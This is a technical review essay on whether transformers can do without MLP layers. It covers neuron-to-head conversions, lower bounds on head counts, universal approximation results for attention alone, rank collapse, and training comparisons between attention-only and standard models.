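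With internal dimension 128, the number of multiplications is again the main problem. The query, key, value and output projections take 256 times as many multiplications as the MLP layer, and the scores and weighted averages add another 21 times the MLP layer's number.

Nearly all of this work is wasted, because the mask gives zero weight to all but two scores in each row. Code that computes only those two scores does the same arithmetic as the MLP layer, with 8D²N multiplications and 4DN exponentials.

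The same goes for generating text one token at a time. Standard code keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions in memory. For a GPT-3 layer, the new heads would add four times as much of this data as the 96 original heads need, and the new heads would never use it.

In February 2023, Huben called the conversion a major slowdown and added that the heads could run in parallel. This saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. The slowdown comes from using general attention code on heads that don't need it, so it isn't inherent in the construction. Specialized code could at best match the speed of the MLP layer, so the conversion can't make the model faster. Huben and Morris's open question about whether attention-only models could compete on speed concerns models with different weights from those their theorem constructs.

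### Could fewer heads do the same work?

When Huben posted the first version, one reader objected that going from 12 heads to about 3,000 made the method useless for real models. Another hoped for a conversion between networks of more similar size. Huben replied that he saw no obvious way to reduce the number of heads, and described the efficiency as "interesting trivia" level. The second reader agreed that reducing it looked hard, and suggested training one kind of layer at various sizes to imitate the other, to find which sizes are equivalent.

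The conversion uses 49,152 heads for the activation function and far fewer for the linear parts of an MLP layer. In the three-layer version, Huben counted 384 ordinary GPT-3 heads for V1, the linear map into the hidden layer. Even 384 is more than necessary, because V1 has rank at most D, and 96 heads of internal dimension 128 can cover that rank.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that unmasked heads with different QK matrices cannot be merged into fewer heads. If the outputs of such heads sum to zero on every input, all their OV matrices must be zero. So 100 heads with different QK matrices and nonzero OV matrices cannot compute the same function as 99 heads. Otherwise, subtracting the 99 from the 100 and merging any heads with equal QK matrices would leave at least one nonzero head in a sum that is always zero. *Functional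 Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for whole layers. Under mild assumptions, two attention layers that compute the same function have the same number of heads.

*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that much less information is enough to tell such layers apart. The paper considers unmasked heads whose output is a single number at the last position. If we merge heads with equal QK matrices and drop those that cancel, the outputs on three-token texts determine all the remaining heads.

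These theorems don't cover the mask that the neuron construction uses. Take the identity

```
SiLU(x·v) w  −  SiLU(−x·v) w  −  (x·v) w  =  0
```

Each term is the output of one head that can attend only to the current position and the bias token. The head for the last term has a QK matrix of zeros, so it divides its attention equally between the two. The three QK matrices are different and the OV matrices are not zero, but the heads' outputs still cancel.

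This identity lets two neurons with input vectors v and −v share one nonlinear head, leaving a linear remainder. If a GPT-3 layer consisted entirely of such pairs, 24,576 heads could compute the nonlinear part and 96 ordinary heads the linear part. However, there is no reason to expect exact pairs in trained layers.

Without parallel input vectors, a single layer allows no such saving. No published theorem seems to cover this case, but it follows from a direct argument. Suppose a layer of heads, with one bias token, exactly emulates l neurons with nonzero output vectors, and no neuron's input vector is a multiple of another's.

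1. Consider a text with only one position, whose row is x. Every head can then attend to at most that position and the bias token, whatever its mask. Its output is σ(s(x)) times a linear function of x plus constants, where s(x) is the difference between the two scores. This difference is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the entries of x.
2. Both sides of the equation are analytic, so they must also agree when the entries of x are complex numbers. The neuron with input vector v becomes infinite where x·v = iπ, because exp(−iπ) = −1 makes the denominator of the sigmoid zero. The other neurons are finite at almost every point of this set, so one of the heads has to become infinite there too.
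3. A head becomes infinite only where s(x) is an odd multiple of iπ. Because s has real coefficients, this can happen on the whole set x·v = iπ only if s depends on x through x·v alone.
4. The same head therefore can't supply the infinities of another neuron, whose input vector points in a different direction. Each neuron needs its own head.

So one head per neuron is the minimum for exact emulation in one layer with one bias token. A larger internal dimension doesn't lower that minimum, which confirms the earlier suspicion that two neurons can't share a head.

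The argument fails when the heads are spread over several layers, because later heads can use the output of earlier ones. Counting parameters gives a much weaker bound in that case. An MLP layer has 8D² parameters and an ordinary head has 4dD, so reproducing any possible MLP layer exactly takes at least about 2D/d heads in total, if the residual stream has about the same width. For GPT-3 this bound is 192 heads, while the construction uses 49,152. Nothing published seems to narrow this gap.

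### Lower bounds for Boolean functions

Theorists have found exact head counts for a different task, computing yes-or-no functions of n bits with one attention layer. Each bit has its own position, and the answer comes from a final query position. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proved that n-bit parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd, needs exactly n heads, even with unlimited width and numerical precision.

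Their proof that k heads cannot compute the parity of k+1 bits starts from the fact that each head's output is a fraction with a positive denominator. Multiplying by all k denominators turns the model's decision into the sign of a sum of products. Each product has k factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit, so every product does not depend on at least one of the k+1 bits. If this sum is added up over all inputs, with a plus sign for even parity and a minus sign for odd, the total is zero, because flipping a bit that a product does not depend on changes the sign but not the product. A model that computed parity correctly would have a positive total.

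*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to every function that depends only on the number of ones. The minimum number of heads is the number of times the answer changes as that number goes from 0 to n. For three bits, "at least two ones" changes once and needs one head, "exactly one one" changes twice and needs two, and parity changes three times and needs three. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol derived this result in a run of about nine and a half hours, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

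In general, a function needs at least as many heads as its threshold degree, the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the right answer. This bound isn't always tight. Viswanathan and colleagues give a ten-bit function with threshold degree 2 that needs at least three heads. Rajaraman and colleagues show that 2ⁿ heads are enough for any n-bit function, and that almost all such functions need at least some constant times 2ⁿ/n² heads.

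These results establish that width and precision cannot replace heads, at least in one layer. They don't determine how many heads are needed to implement an MLP layer, whose neurons read all their inputs from a single row and return real numbers instead of a yes or no. They also don't cover approximating a trained MLP layer to a useful accuracy, which is the case that matters most in practice. Fewer heads might well be enough for that, since some neurons may contribute little, but removing those neurons would shrink the MLP layer just as much. The experiment proposed in the forum exchange, training attention layers of various sizes to imitate an MLP layer, would test whether the number of heads can be reduced further than that.

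## What can attention compute without MLP layers, and where does it fail?

Theorem 3 rewrites a given neuron as a head. Separately, several papers since 2024 show that attention layers alone have the universal approximation property, meaning they can approximate every continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. Some of these results use a single head. However, other theorems show that attention without MLP layers reduces every text to identical rows, or computes little more than a linear map. The two groups of theorems are about slightly different architectures.

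### One head as a lookup table

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, begin with a clipped linear function. It takes a weighted sum z = x·v + t of a row x and limits it to an interval from a to b:

```
clip(z)  =  a if z < a,    z if a ≤ z ≤ b,    b if z > b
```

With a = 0 and a large b, this is ReLU for all z up to b. One head approximates it as follows:

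1. Cut the interval into p equal parts and take the lower end of each as an anchor, L_k = a + k(b − a)/p, for k = 0, …, p − 1.
2. Before the attention layer, apply a fixed map that lengthens the table from N rows to p and adds columns for the anchors. Row k now holds the anchor L_k next to whatever token was there.
3. Choose QK so that a position with weighted sum z gives row k the score β k (2z − L_0 − L_k), where β is a large constant.
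4. Choose OV so that the head reads L_k from row k.

The score in step 3 comes from the squared distance between z and the anchor:

```
(z − L_k)² − (z − L_0)²  =  −((b − a)/p) k (2z − L_0 − L_k)
```

The second term on the left is the same for every k, so the nearest anchor has the highest score. With a large β, the softmax puts almost all the attention there. (The proof sketch prints the scores with the opposite sign, which would select the farthest anchor.)

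On the interval from 0 to 1 with p = 4, the anchors are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For z = 0.6, their scores are 0, 0.95β, 1.4β and 1.35β. At β = 100, the head puts 0.993 of its attention on the anchor 0.5 and nearly all the rest on 0.75, and returns 0.502.

The error is at most

```
(b − a)/p  +  max(|a|, |b|) ε
```

The first term is the distance between neighbouring anchors. Most values of z are within half that distance of an anchor, but the top anchor lies a full step below b. The second term covers attention that leaks to the wrong anchors. If z is halfway between two anchors, the head splits its attention between them, which does no harm because the output still lies between the two. Only the third-best anchor and those beyond it matter, and their scores are at least β(b − a)/p below the best. So the leak stays below ε if

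```
β > (p/(b − a)) ln(p/ε)
```

For an interval of length 10, 1000 anchors and a leak of one in a million, β is about 2,070.

This head is more accurate when it averages nearby anchors than when it selects a single one. With β = p/(b − a), the attention weights form a narrow bell curve around z, and the errors of the anchors on either side nearly cancel. With 100 anchors between 0 and 1 and z = 0.603, selecting one anchor returns 0.60, while averaging is off by about 0.000003. Near a and b, the bell curve is cut off, and the error can still be about one step.

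Unlike a neuron-emulating head, this head copies nothing from the token at its own position. Its output comes entirely from the stored anchors, so it stays in the interval from a to b, while a SiLU neuron's output grows with z.

If row k stores g(L_k) instead of the anchor L_k, the head approximates g(z) for any continuous function g. One head with enough stored rows can therefore approximate a GeLU neuron as closely as desired on a bounded range, whereas the generalised SiLU leaves an error of up to 0.020. For ReLU, the lookup table needs 1000 anchors to cover z from 0 to 10 with an error of 0.01, while SiLU(28z)/28 has the same accuracy for every z and needs only the bias token.

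### Where the extra rows come from

Strictly speaking, the map in step 2 is affine, though Hu and colleagues call it a linear transformation. A linear map would turn a table of zeros into zeros, so it couldn't insert the anchors. The affine map supplies rows with fixed content, as the bias token does in Theorem 3.

The construction also assumes that every position can attend to every row. Under a causal mask, the first position could attend to only one anchor. A causal language model would need p extra tokens before the text, and a mask or pseudo-mask to keep the head from attending to the text.

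A second theorem avoids the longer table by using more heads. Each of H heads stores N − 2 anchors and covers its own part of the interval. The two remaining rows store zeros. A position whose z lies outside a head's part attends to one of these rows, so that head outputs zero, as it does when an inactive neuron attends to the bias token. The first error term becomes (b − a)/((N − 2)H), so a text of 102 positions needs 10 heads to hold 1000 anchors.

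### Two layers for any continuous function

The step from clipped functions to arbitrary ones uses a second, larger lookup table, whose entries are whole texts:

1. Place a grid over the bounded set of input tables X. For each grid point, build a bump function out of ReLUs that is about 1 near that point and about 0 elsewhere.
2. Let the first attention layer approximate all the bump functions in parallel.
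3. Apply a fixed linear map that places each bump value next to the target function's value at that grid point.
4. In the second attention layer, let a head attend to the highest bump and return the value stored with it. The output table has N × D entries, so the layer has one such head for each.

Two attention layers can approximate any continuous function from tables to tables. Hu and colleagues prove this in two theorems, one bounding the average error and the other the largest error.

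The construction needs a very large number of heads because its first layer uses D heads for every grid point. For a text of two positions with D = 5, a grid with 10 values per entry has 10¹⁰ points, so the first layer needs 50 billion heads.

The linear maps before and between the layers also contribute to the computation, because they can combine positions in a fixed way that depends on N. No attention head with a fixed mask and fixed weights does this for texts of every length. "Attention only" here therefore means two attention layers plus these maps.

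An indirect proof that attention alone is universal was probably available in 2023, although Hu and colleagues believe their later result is the first. Yun and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers with MLP layers can approximate any continuous function that treats all positions alike. Huben and Morris's conversion extends this result to attention-only transformers on bounded inputs. The 2019 construction needs a number of layers that grows exponentially with the size of the table, so Hu and colleagues' reduction to two layers is a real advance.

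### Numerical tests of the error rates

Hu and colleagues also trained small models to check the predicted rates. In one test, a single attention layer learned clipped linear functions from 1,000 random sequences of 50 positions, with a fifth held out for testing. In another, two attention layers learned from 50,000 examples to imitate a random ReLU network that read the whole sequence. In both, the test error averaged over ten random seeds fell roughly as 1/p and 1/H.

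This supports the theorem less than it seems to, because the reported error is the mean squared error. If the error falls as 1/p, its square should fall as 1/p², so doubling p should cut the squared error to a quarter instead of a half. The measured errors therefore shrank more slowly than the theorem's bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about the best possible weights and the tests used weights that gradient descent found in 50 passes through the data (three in the second test).

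The first test may also be easier than it looks. The inputs are uniform between −5 and 5 and the weights are standard normal, so with 10 numbers per row, z has a standard deviation of about 9. If the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5, roughly 95% of the targets are exactly a or b, and the model mostly has to learn the sign of z.

The plots of attention weights fit this. For a narrow interval, positions attend mainly to the first and last anchors, and for wider intervals they also attend to the anchors in between. But the researchers had written the anchors into the keys in advance for these plots. The plots are therefore evidence that a trained head can use a lookup table it has been given, but they don't show whether training would produce one unaided.

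### One layer with one head

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) need only one layer with one head in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*. They take m affine functions of the input, y₁(x), …, y_m(x), each a weighted sum plus a constant, and divide the inputs into m regions according to which function is largest (ties aside). The head computes the m functions as attention scores, and a sharp softmax selects the largest. The OV matrix then returns a value stored for that region.

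The regions can be as simple as "all inputs closest to this point". For centres c₁, …, c_m, set

```
yᵢ(x)  =  2 x·cᵢ − |cᵢ|²  =  |x|² − |x − cᵢ|²
```

The largest yᵢ then belongs to the nearest centre. The anchors in the earlier construction are the one-dimensional case. For example, to approximate x² with centres 0, 0.5 and 1, the head stores their squares, 0, 0.25 and 1. At x = 0.6, the scores before sharpening are 0, 0.35 and 0.2, so the head returns 0.25, while the true value is 0.36. Using more centres reduces the error.

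For functions of a whole text, the regions divide the set of all possible tables. Liu and colleagues prove that the head can then approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set with a small error at every input. They also prove that it can approximate any integrable function with a small average error. The result for continuous functions extends to cross-attention, in which queries and keys come from different sequences.

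The result assumes a layer in front of the head that computes

```
P₁ X Q₁ + P₂ X Q₂ + … + R
```

The matrices on both sides of X can combine positions and change the number of positions, and R adds constants. This layer contains no nonlinearity, but it supplies every fixed row the head needs. Because it can also treat each position differently, the lack of positional encodings is less remarkable.

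### Fixed prefixes

The fixed rows can also be a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the text while the model's weights stay frozen. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that one attention head can approximate any continuous function, given a prefix chosen for that function. It also bounds the prefix length needed for a given precision. For sequence-to-sequence functions, the depth of the paper's transformer grows linearly with sequence length.

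At first this seems to conflict with an earlier limit on what prefixes can do. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis, describes both results and explains how they fit together. A prefix cannot change how a head distributes its attention *within* the text. It adds terms to the softmax denominator, and these reduce the weights on all the text positions by the same factor. If m is the share of attention on the prefix, the head's output is

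```
(1 − m) × (output without the prefix)  +  m × (weighted average of the prefix values)
```

But m and the weights inside the prefix depend on the attending row, and this dependence can approximate any continuous function. According to Petrov, the model itself does not have to grow as the required precision increases. The neuron-emulating head is a simple case of the formula in which the prefix is a single token with value zero, m is σ(−x·v), and the output without the prefix is (x·v) w.

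The head's weights don't even need to be trained. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, use a single softmax attention layer with random weights and no MLP. They find a prompt by solving linear equations that make the attention scores match the exponents of a bell curve. The head then averages stored function values, with weights that fall off with distance from the input. This is a classical statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and it resembles the softer version of the anchor head. The achievable error depends on the number of directions in which the inputs vary, a number that can be much smaller than the width of the table.

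These results don't imply that such prompts are easy to find in practice. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) makes this point about the 2024 prefix result, which has a constructive proof but no optimisation or experiments.

### A conversion that keeps the activation functions

Kratsios and Furuya (2025) prove in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* that any MLP can be converted into a transformer with the same depth and width, N heads per layer, and at most twice as many nonzero parameters. This sounds very close to Huben and Morris's result.

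Their transformer, however, applies a trainable activation function to the table before the attention heads in every layer. The heads replace only the MLP's weight matrices, so this conversion doesn't show that attention can replace a neuron's nonlinearity. Their query and key matrices are zero, which makes every attention weight 1/N. The proof also requires value matrices that can single out one position, because an ordinary head with equal weights would give every position the same average.

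Kratsios and Furuya's main theorem is that MLPs with trainable activation functions can also approximate any continuous function of a context and a query, provided the order of the context doesn't matter. They conclude that universality cannot explain why transformers outperform MLPs. By the same reasoning, the universality of attention-only models is no reason to expect them to match standard transformers in practice.

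### Rank collapse

The best-known negative result is in *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021). The paper studies a stack of attention layers with no MLP layers and no residual connections, so each layer's output replaces the table. Under certain conditions, all rows of the table become practically identical after a few layers. This is called rank collapse because a table with identical rows has rank one.

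To see why it happens so fast, write each row as a common vector plus a small deviation. When two positions attend to the same row j, their scores differ by a part that is the same for every j, which softmax ignores, and a part that is the product of two deviations. Their attention weights are therefore almost equal. Applying almost equal weights to rows that are themselves almost equal multiplies in a third small factor. If r measures the size of the deviations, each layer reduces it to at most c r³, where c depends on the weights. After L layers the bound is

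```
c^((3^L − 1)/2) × r^(3^L)
```

The exponent of r is itself exponential in L, so the convergence is doubly exponential.

The smallest possible example has two positions with one number each, r and −r. Let OV be 1 and QK be a number q. Position 1 has a score of qr² with itself and −qr² with position 2, so it outputs

```
r (σ(2qr²) − σ(−2qr²))  =  r tanh(qr²)
```

Position 2 outputs the negative of this. For small r, tanh(qr²) is about qr², and the output is about qr³. Starting from r = 0.5, three layers give:

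| | q = 1 | q = 100 | q = 1, with a residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After layer 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| After layer 2 | 0.0018 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| After layer 3 | 0.000000006 | 0.5 | 1.38 |

With q = 100, each position attends almost entirely to itself, and the decline is too slow to notice. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it guarantees convergence only for small deviations and bounded weights. With H heads, the bound on the weights must satisfy 4 × bound × H < √d, where d is the internal dimension. Dong and colleagues call this condition pessimistic because their experiments showed collapse well outside it.

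A residual connection keeps the original rows in the sum, so the collapse need not happen. Dong and colleagues prove only that infinitely many choices of weights avoid it, such as setting all OV matrices to zero, and they leave a tight lower bound open. In their experiments on three transformer architectures, the pure attention stack collapsed quickly, and residual connections were the most important protection. MLP layers help less. They slow the convergence by multiplying c by a factor that measures how strongly the MLP can enlarge differences.

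Dong and colleagues also conclude that layer normalisation plays no role, since rescaling a table can't increase its rank. But layer normalisation can make nearly identical rows very different without increasing the rank. For example, it turns the rows (5.01, 4.99) and (4.99, 5.01) into (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

### A single position

Ndubuaku and colleagues, who also trained attention-only models, give two propositions about networks with residual connections. The first restates that an attention layer is linear once its attention weights are fixed. Apart from normalisation, all nonlinearity must therefore come from how those weights change with the text.

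With only one position in the context, the weights can't change. The second proposition works out the consequence for a network of L layers with RMS normalisation:

```
x_L  =  (I + B_L/ρ_L) ⋯ (I + B_1/ρ_1) x_0
```

Each B is a fixed matrix, and ρ is the root mean square of the row entering that layer. The whole network is a linear map adjusted by L numbers, regardless of its width or number of heads.

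These L numbers make the map nonlinear, but they cannot produce a SiLU neuron. Changing the sign of x₀ leaves every ρ the same and only changes the sign of the output. The network can therefore compute only odd functions, for which f(−x) = −f(x), at any depth, and SiLU isn't odd.

Without position encoding, the same restriction applies to longer texts that repeat one token, because a weighted average of identical rows is the same whatever the weights.

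### Why the results do not conflict

A bias token removes the single-position restriction. With enough heads, it gives universal approximation for functions of a single row, because heads can approximate ReLU neurons and networks with one layer of ReLU neurons are universal approximators. The constructions with anchors or prefixes achieve the same with fewer heads but more fixed rows.

The positive results avoid rank collapse in other ways. Huben and Morris's conversion has residual connections. Its masks alone would also prevent collapse, because the theorem assumes that every position attends to the whole text. Hu and colleagues use no residual connections, but their construction has only two layers and needs a very large β, which violates the bound on the weights. Pseudo-masks with a large Ω also violate this bound.

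Using fewer heads but more fixed rows is impractical for a typical MLP layer. In GPT-2 Small, each row has 768 entries. Even a grid with two values per entry would have 2⁷⁶⁸ points, about 10²³¹, and a single head would need a fixed row for each point. The neuron-by-neuron conversion needs only 3,072 heads and one bias token. A lookup table is practical only if the rows vary in very few directions.

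## Do attention-only transformers trained from scratch match standard ones?

The theorems so far show that good weights exist for attention-only transformers, but not that training produces them. The main experiments comparing trained attention-only and standard language models date from 2019, 2025 and 2026. Nobody has shown that any of these trained models contains heads that emulate neurons, so the experiments test the broader claim that transformers can do without MLP layers, not the construction itself.

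### One head over many stored vectors

The 2019 work starts from a different way of turning an MLP layer into attention. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, treat the whole layer as one head that attends to l stored vectors instead of to the text. To get there, they drop the bias terms and replace ReLU with a softmax over all the neurons:

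```
MLP layer:  ReLU(x·v₁) w₁ + … + ReLU(x·v_l) w_l
one head:   p₁ w₁ + … + p_l w_l,    with p = softmax(x·v₁, …, x·v_l)
```

This is the key-value view of MLP layers described earlier, and it predates the paper. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace it to an appendix in the third version of *Attention Is All You Need*.

This replacement is not exact, unlike the construction in Theorem 3, which uses one head per neuron. Softmax makes each neuron's weight depend on the other neurons' weighted sums. Take three neurons with sums of 3, 0 and 0. ReLU multiplies the first output vector by 3 and the others by 0, while softmax gives weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. If the second sum also rises to 3, ReLU still multiplies the first vector by 3, but its softmax weight falls to 0.49. If all three sums are −5, the ReLU layer adds nothing, while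 the softmax layer adds a third of each output vector. Because of these differences, the new layer's weights have to come from training.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues then merged the stored vectors into the ordinary attention layers. Each head has its own learned keys and values, called persistent vectors. It appends them to the keys and values computed from the text and applies one softmax over both. If each head has one persistent key-value pair for every neuron in the MLP layer, the merged layer has as many parameters as the attention and MLP layers it replaces.

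They trained these models on Wikipedia text. The small character-level models had 18 layers and 1,024 persistent vectors per head, and the larger ones had 36 layers and 2,048 vectors per head. The character-level scores are in bits per character and the word-level score is a perplexity. Lower is better for both.

| Test | With persistent vectors | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| enwik8 (characters), small | 1.01 (39M parameters) | 1.02 (39M) |
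| enwik8, large | 0.98 (114M) | 0.98 (209M) |
| text8 (characters), small | 1.11 (38M) | 1.11 (38M) |
| text8, large | 1.08 (114M) | 1.07 (209M) |
| WikiText-103 (words) | 20.6 (133M) | 24.0 (151M) |

In the first four rows, both models use a method that lets each head learn how far back to attend. The standard model in the last row, Transformer-XL, doesn't use this method, so its higher perplexity may have little to do with MLP layers.

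Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the persistent vectors from the large text8 model, which made it an attention-only transformer in the strict sense, and it performed poorly. The removal also cut the model from 114 million parameters to 38 million, so we can't tell how much of the poor performance came from lacking MLP layers and how much from having fewer parameters.

Other variants kept the persistent vectors but arranged them differently. A model with separate attention and softmax-MLP layers did worse than the merged one, so replacing ReLU with softmax wasn't enough by itself. Reserving half of the heads for the text and half for the persistent vectors also worked badly, but half of that variant's persistent vectors went unused, so it had fewer parameters. A converted transformer divides its heads in a similar way, but its neuron-emulating heads don't compete with each other, so this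 result probably doesn't apply to it.

### What do the stored vectors store?

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* fairly objects that the success of persistent vectors reveals little about what MLP layers do in an ordinary transformer. The researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103. For each neuron, they collected the 25 training-data prefixes that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns.

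The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. One neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 13 responded to texts ending partway through a time range. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording, while those in the upper layers were more often about meaning.

The output vectors were related to what comes next. The researchers converted each one into a ranking of possible next tokens and compared the top-ranked token with the token that followed the neuron's most strongly activating text. These tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers, they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. Although this is far above chance, most neurons do not simply store a pattern and its continuation. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the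 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's top prediction.

If MLP layers store much of a model's knowledge, a model without them should do worst where the preceding text gives few clues about the next token. A later experiment tested this prediction.

### A comparison with three controls

Removing the MLP layers from a transformer reduces its parameters, computation and number of layers at once. In July 2026, Ndubuaku and colleagues at the company Cactus Compute published a study that controls for each of these separately. They compared attention-only models with standard ones at 6 million to 87 million parameters, trained on up to 105 billion tokens. Most of the training text came from SYNTH, a synthetic corpus full of worked reasoning.

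The main attention-only model has 20 layers and a width of D = 512. Each layer has half as many key and value heads as query heads, so it has about 3D² parameters. The standard models add a SwiGLU layer with 4D neurons and 12D² parameters to each attention layer. A standard block therefore has about as many parameters as five attention-only layers, and 4 standard blocks have about as many as the 20-layer model.

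The comparison uses validation loss in nats, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lead of 0.47 nats means the better model gave that token about 1.6 times as much probability, as a geometric average.

| Model | Parameters | Training operations per token | Loss | Lead over attention-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only, 20 layers | 24M | 0.40 billion | 2.069 | – |
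| Standard, equal parameters, 4 blocks | 24M | 0.20 billion | 2.065 | about 0.006 |
| Standard, equal computation, 9 blocks | 43M | 0.39 billion | 1.806 | 0.263 |
| Standard, equal depth, 20 blocks | 87M | 0.72 billion | 1.598 | 0.470 |

(The loss in the second row leaves out one unstable run, and the lead of 0.006 comes from pairs of runs with the same random seed.)

Deleting MLP layers without replacing them therefore makes a transformer noticeably worse, but using the freed parameters for more attention layers removes nearly all of the difference. For this kind of text and at this size, the number of parameters seems to matter much more than whether they are in MLP neurons or attention heads.

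At a context of 2,048 tokens, the attention-only model needs about twice the computation to reach this result. Computing attention scores and weighted averages uses no parameters but takes work that grows with the length of the text, and 20 layers do five times as much of this work as 4. For developers limited by computing time, the comparison at equal computation is more relevant, and there the standard model does clearly better. This is the best answer so far to Huben and Morris's open question about training speed, and it is unfavourable to attention-only models.

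Ndubuaku and colleagues suggest that attention-only models could suit devices with little memory, where parameter count is the limit. But a model that generates text must also store keys and values for every earlier token in every layer. At 2,048 tokens, the keys and values in the 20-layer model contain about 21 million numbers, nearly as many as its 24 million weights. Those in the 4-block standard model contain about 4 million.

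The comparison is unusually careful about training settings. The learning rate was tuned separately for each architecture, and the search range was extended whenever the best value lay at its edge. With the Muon optimiser, the best rate for the standard model was twice that for the attention-only model, so a shared rate would have favoured one of them. Both architectures were trained on the same data in the same order.

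### How certain is the gap of 0.006?

The equal-parameter comparison used three random seeds per architecture. In two pairs, the standard model led by 0.0055 and 0.0054 nats. In the third, the attention-only model led by 0.049 nats because the standard run became unstable at the end of training. That run had stayed within 0.002 nats of another standard run until step 99,000 of about 100,000, but its gradients tripled in size over the last 800 steps.

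Leaving out the failed standard run is reasonable, since it doesn't show what the architecture can normally achieve. However, Ndubuaku and colleagues also leave out the healthy attention-only run paired with it when they report the gap. The published averages imply that this run's loss was about 2.0646, close to the 2.0650 average of the two healthy standard runs. Comparing all three attention-only runs with those two reduces the gap to about 0.0035.

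Ndubuaku and colleagues call the gap a tiny but real effect, noting that it is 3.7 times the 0.0015 difference between two mathematically equivalent versions of the same model. But the attention-only runs differ from one another by about as much as the gap, so five healthy runs are too few to rule out a gap of zero. The close agreement between 0.0055 and 0.0054 may be partly luck.

The gap shrank with more training, from 0.046 nats at 5 billion tokens to 0.019 at 30 billion, in models trained separately for each budget. The 5-billion-token figure comes from training each architecture with its own best optimiser. With Muon for both, the gap at that budget is 0.029, so it still declines steadily with more training.

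The 24-million-parameter models were trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. A common rule for the best use of computation, applied in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues, 2026), comes to about 20. Near-parity might therefore be specific to small models that have learned about as much as their parameters can hold.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Ndubuaku and colleagues compared attention-only and standard models at five sizes, training each model on 31.5 billion tokens. At the smallest size, where the standard model had only two blocks, the attention-only model did better by 0.045 nats. From 16 million to 57 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, the standard model did better by a steady 0.02 nats, even though the larger models had far fewer tokens per parameter. Nobody has measured whether longer training also closes the gap at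 the larger sizes.

### Where do the attention-only models fall behind?

Each SYNTH document consists of a query, a reasoning trace and an answer, so Ndubuaku and colleagues could measure the gap in each part. Positive numbers mean that the standard model is better:

| Part of the document | Share of tokens | Gap at 31B tokens | Gap at 105B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 5.8% | +0.052 | +0.038 |
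| Reasoning trace | 57.2% | +0.008 | −0.004 |
| Answer | 35.9% | +0.011 | −0.007 |
| Whole document | 100% | +0.011 | −0.0025 |

The query comes first, so the model has little earlier text to draw on and must predict from what its weights store. This fits the idea that MLP layers act as a memory, and the result that an attention-only network is almost linear when the context has only one position.

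Both models had already seen about 99.9% of these documents in training, because only the raw corpus had the necessary labels. The table therefore compares the models fairly on equally familiar text, but it doesn't measure how well they predict new text. The overlap with the training data may partly explain why the attention-only model is slightly ahead overall here but slightly behind on the held-out documents.

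Ndubuaku and colleagues also had to revise their memory explanation to one about tokens with little useful context. They had predicted that the gap would be largest on answers to memorisation exercises, but it wasn't, and by 105 billion tokens the attention-only model was ahead even on those.

They tested the revised version on fineweb-edu, a collection of educational web pages where much of the text depends on general knowledge. Before training, they predicted a loss gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats between models of equal size. The measured gap was 0.040, with losses of 3.013 for the attention-only model and 2.973 for the standard one.

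The prediction was easier to meet than it sounds. After 31.5 billion tokens, the amount these models trained on, the gap on SYNTH was already about 0.02, so the result would have landed at the edge of the predicted range even if web text had made no difference. The doubling of the gap on web text is better evidence than the successful prediction, though it comes from a single pair of models. It also means that the 0.006 figure applies to a favourable kind of text. No run on web text has reached 105 billion tokens, so it is unknown whether the gap shrinks there too.

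Benchmark results are mixed. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the prompt includes a passage with the answer. After training on 105 billion tokens, the attention-only models answered 74.2% correctly, compared with 66.1% for standard models of equal size. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the standard models led 13.4% to 11.1%. Ndubuaku and colleagues interpret LAMBADA as a test of recall for models trained on SYNTH. But after training on web text, the attention-only model led 20.3% to 18.1%, and the largest standard model, which had by far the best validation loss, scored only 11.1%.

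They explain the reversal by saying that whether a task needs recall depends on how closely it matches the training data. This may be true, but it could explain either outcome on LAMBADA, so the LAMBADA result is weak evidence for it. Scores on most of the other benchmarks, including the broad knowledge test MMLU, were close to chance at this model size.

### What keeps a deep attention stack trainable?

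All the main models in the study use QK-normalisation, which rescales every query and key to a fixed length before the model computes attention scores. These heads have an internal dimension of 64, so each query and key starts with a length of √64 = 8. After the usual division by √64, every score lies between −8 and 8 until training changes the learned gains.

Without QK-normalisation, the 20-layer attention-only model failed to train and ended with a loss of 8.28. None of the predictions included this failure. Ndubuaku and colleagues claim it only for the learning rate they had tuned with normalisation, so a lower rate might have worked.

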